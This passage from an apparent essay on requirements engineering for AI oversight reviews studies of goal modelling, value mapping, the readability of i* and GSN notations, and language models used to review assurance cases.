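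These requirements are sensible, and the path from gap to requirement is easy to follow for the paralegal but much harder for the lawyer. She receives no goal in the second or third step, because the other subgoal goes to the software, and she reappears only at the end, to audit logs. None of the requirements specifies who is accountable for a bad contract, which was the problem with ownership.

The table also fits the example imperfectly. It describes this accountability gap as approving results that the reviewer has no authority to modify, but this paralegal can modify them and lacks only the evidence to do so. Mao and colleagues recommend the tables as a shortcut, but an analyst who relied on this one might give the paralegal more authority when she needed better explanations.

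### Twenty-four analysts and two experts

Mao and colleagues tested the method on 24 people, of whom 17 were computer science students and three were software engineers. Each participant analysed two short hospital scenarios. In one, an assistant works out treatment plans with a physician. In the other, a system sends follow-up summaries to discharged patients, largely by itself. The design was *within-subject*, meaning that everyone tried both methods. Participants used plain goal modelling, which has only the five steps, for one scenario and the extended version, which adds patterns, roles and gaps, for the other.

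Two experts then scored the documents from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which method had produced each one. They first scored separately, then agreed on a score wherever they had differed.

| Quality | Plain | Extended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 | +0.04 |
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 | +0.79 |
| Process traceability | 3.79 | 3.71 | −0.08 |
| Feasibility | 3.75 | 3.96 | +0.21 |
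| Representational traceability | 3.67 | 4.46 | +0.79 |
| Conformance | 4.21 | 4.58 | +0.38 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 | +0.17 |

Across 24 documents for each method, the total completeness scores differ by one point. Plain goal modelling leads by only two points in total on process traceability, which measures whether a reader can follow the reasoning from the analysis to the requirements. The extended method leads by 19 points on consistency.

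So the table of gaps hardly helped people find more oversight concerns, though it may have helped them fit those concerns together. This is mildly encouraging for plain goal modelling. Given five instructions and about half an hour, a group of mostly students covered oversight nearly as fully as they did with a catalogue of twenty gaps. But with a score of 3.63, many concerns could still be missing. The comparison also can't show that goal models are better than ordinary prose, because everybody used a goal model both times.

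The large gains are less certain than they look. Mao and colleagues say they balanced the order of the tasks, but in their step-by-step procedure everyone uses plain goal modelling first and the extended method second. Only the pairing of scenarios with methods varied, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The experts may also have guessed which method was used when a document mentioned patterns and gaps. Representational traceability favours the extended method by definition, because it requires explicit links between patterns, roles, gaps and requirements, and plain goal modelling has no patterns or gaps.

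Participants preferred the extended method. When asked whether it was better at process traceability, they gave an average of 4.08 on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement, although the experts scored it slightly lower than the other method. Mao and colleagues suggest that participants followed the chain of reasoning in their heads but didn't write all of it down. That would be a serious weakness in a method meant to support accountability, because a later investigator would have only the document.

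A small sample of students can't show how experienced engineers or compliance officers would perform, or what happens when a client disputes a requirement. The study also left out managerial authority, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that organisations may shift liability for AI errors onto designated human reviewers even when the documentation is transparent. The scores are for documents, and nobody built the two systems, so the study provides no evidence about whether the requirements would keep anyone responsible.

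### Values in goal models that already exist

Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying human values from goal models*, worked in the opposite direction, from goals to values. They used *motivational goal models* drawn by partners in Pharaon, a 40-partner European project that develops digital services to help older people stay healthy and independent. These models include goals for how people should feel, such as "informed" or "safe", as well as goals for what the system should do.

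Five analysts, all co-authors of the study, took 46 of these emotional goals from six models made in Italy, Slovenia and the Netherlands. They matched each goal to values from Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten categories. The analysts first worked alone, then settled their differences in workshops led by one of the five, a social scientist who knew the theory well.

The analysts found 79 occurrences of values, covering nine of the ten categories. Security accounted for 20 and self-direction for 15. The same word could stand for different values depending on whose goal it described. When an older person wanted to feel informed about her health, the analysts chose independence, self-respect, health and a sense of belonging. For a relative who also wanted to feel informed about it, they chose helpfulness, responsibility and social power, because a carer also needs some control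 over people and resources. An analyst who removes the roles from a model therefore loses information about its values.

The case is good evidence that people can reconstruct values from requirements, as van de Poel's question "for the sake of what?" suggests. It is weaker evidence that these were the right values, since Iqbal and colleagues had not yet checked them with the older people or their carers. The five analysts also agreed on a single list in a workshop, which doesn't show how much their individual views had differed. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that any requirements engineer on a project who has studied Schwartz's theory could do the mapping. That seems optimistic, because an expert in the theory had led their own discussions.

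Analysts using the method can find only the values on its list. Schwartz's items include "responsible" and "authority" but not accountability, so an analyst studying human oversight would have to classify accountability under another value.

The finished table doesn't show conflicts between values either. In the Italian models, the older person's wish to be free of stress partly represents privacy, and the relative's wish to be informed partly represents social power. Both wishes belong to the goal "manage health". A relative who can see every reading may well intrude on the older person's privacy, but the table lists the two values in separate rows. The older person would be well placed to notice this conflict if she could read the model.

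### Reading i* and KAOS

Porter and colleagues, who developed the PRAISE pattern for ethics arguments, call assurance cases accessible to non-specialists. But Silva Junior and colleagues, who studied a body sensor network, say goal models are not accessible to them.

The case against goal models is strong for i*. In *Visual syntax does matter*, Moody, Heymans and Matulevičius (2010) counted 31 concepts in i* but only 16 distinct symbols. Only links share symbols. Nine kinds of contribution link use the same arrow with different labels, and two labels with opposite meanings, *help* and *hurt*, look much alike. A patient checking whether reviews after a dose change help or hurt accountability could get the opposite answer by misreading one word. The later iStar 2.0 kept both labels.

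i* also had no way to divide large diagrams into smaller ones, and diagrams that show actors' internal goals can contain more than 300 elements. Moody and colleagues failed to draw their own theory in i* because the theory's nine principles each contribute to one measurable goal, and the version they used allowed contributions only to softgoals or beliefs. Anyone drawing a values hierarchy with clear-cut norms at both ends of a link would have met the same restriction. Dalpiaz and colleagues wrote the iStar 2.0 guide partly because the many variants of i* made it hard for novices to learn and use consistently.

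Moody and colleagues relied on principles of perception and did not test readers. In *Visual Notation Design 2.0* (2013), Caire, Genon and colleagues showed nine i* symbols, one at a time, to students who knew nothing about goal modelling and asked them to choose each symbol's meaning from a list of nine.

- With the standard symbols, the students were right 17% of the time. Random guessing would give 11%.
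- With the symbols that Moody and colleagues had proposed instead, they were right 39% of the time.
- With drawings by other students, they were right 67% of the time. Researchers had asked 104 novices to draw each concept and used the most common idea.

In another experiment, 83 students studied the symbols before the test. Their error rate was 16% with the standard symbols and 3% with the student drawings. Explaining why a symbol looks as it does also reduced errors, by more than half for the experts' redesign. Researchers later repeated the approach with KAOS and found similar results.

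Silva Junior and colleagues are therefore right about people who see an i* diagram without preparation. But after studying them briefly, students recognised about five in six of the standard symbols, so a key and a short introduction would remove much of this barrier. Patients who are ill or frightened may learn symbols more slowly than students, which is another reason to prefer the novices' drawings.

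Recognising symbols is also only a small part of reading a model. The nine symbols in the tests all stood for actors or for things like goals and tasks, and none stood for the links, which represent the claims about what serves a value. A reader can know that a cloud means a softgoal and still not notice that "accountability" has come to mean complete logs in the model.

Readers may also never see the model. Caire and colleagues cite field and laboratory studies in which end users understood requirements models very poorly and most analysts did not show the models to their customers. If only the analyst sees the model, nurses can't object to its assumption that they are free to refuse.

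### Reading an assurance case

GSN's few elements and plain-language claims should help a newcomer, so Porter and colleagues' view is plausible for a diagram that fits on one page.

But its shapes are as abstract as those of i*. A rectangle is a claim, a parallelogram is a strategy, and only the colour of the arrowhead, black or white, distinguishes support from context. A reader who overlooks that difference might mistake an assumption for something the hospital has shown. The experiments on i* don't show how often this would happen. Even a direct comparison could mislead, since people may understand one language better because of its symbols rather than its concepts. According to *On the Impact of Semantic Transparency on Understanding and Reviewing Social Goal Models* (2025), researchers who compare languages often ignore this possibility.

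Real assurance cases can also be very long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for air traffic control may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Professional reviewers struggle with such cases, and a patient would struggle more. Reviewers usually know less about the system than the writers assume, and may spend so much effort working out the argument that they check its presentation rather than its content.

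A better test than naming symbols would be to show nurses and patients' representatives the argument about the pump and ask which statement they would dispute. Someone who disputes "nurses are free to refuse" and describes a recent incident that contradicts it has understood the argument well enough, even if they can't say what a parallelogram means.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues studied whether language models could do some of the reviewing. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four GSN cases, including one for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. The models reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard, which cover whether the argument is comprehensible, correctly structured, expressed completely and clearly, and able to withstand criticism. The researchers used three styles of prompt and ran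 each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

After agreeing on guidelines with a colleague, one of the researchers scored all of them for informativeness, coherence and usefulness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and a sample review, compared with 2.92 when it had only basic instructions. Scores from one person are subjective, but the effect of better instructions was large for all four models.

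For example, the safety case for the pain-relief pump used the label G3 for two goals. The first, that the designers had dealt with the risk of overdose, had no argument or evidence beneath it, while the same claim about underdosing did have support. DeepSeek-R1's review correctly reported that the first goal lacked evidence and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that both goals lacked support. GPT-4.1 found all five duplicate labels. Every model sometimes missed a goal with nothing beneath it, a gap that an ordinary program can find.

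The models also rated the cases, and their average ratings were fairly similar. But their agreement on individual cases was close to chance (Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15). If a hospital had asked only one model whether its argument was sound, the answer would have depended heavily on which model it chose.

Much stronger models have since replaced these four, so their error rates are a poor guide to what a hospital could expect now. Some of the failures also came from the set-up, because the models criticised cases for relying on outside documents, such as test reports, that nobody had given them. A current model with access to those documents could check whether they support the claims. It could also explain a long case to a patient in plain language and answer her questions, which might help her more than better symbols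 would.

But neither a human nor a machine reviewer is likely to learn from the hospital's documents whether nurses are free to refuse. Someone would have to ask the nurses, preferably without their manager present.
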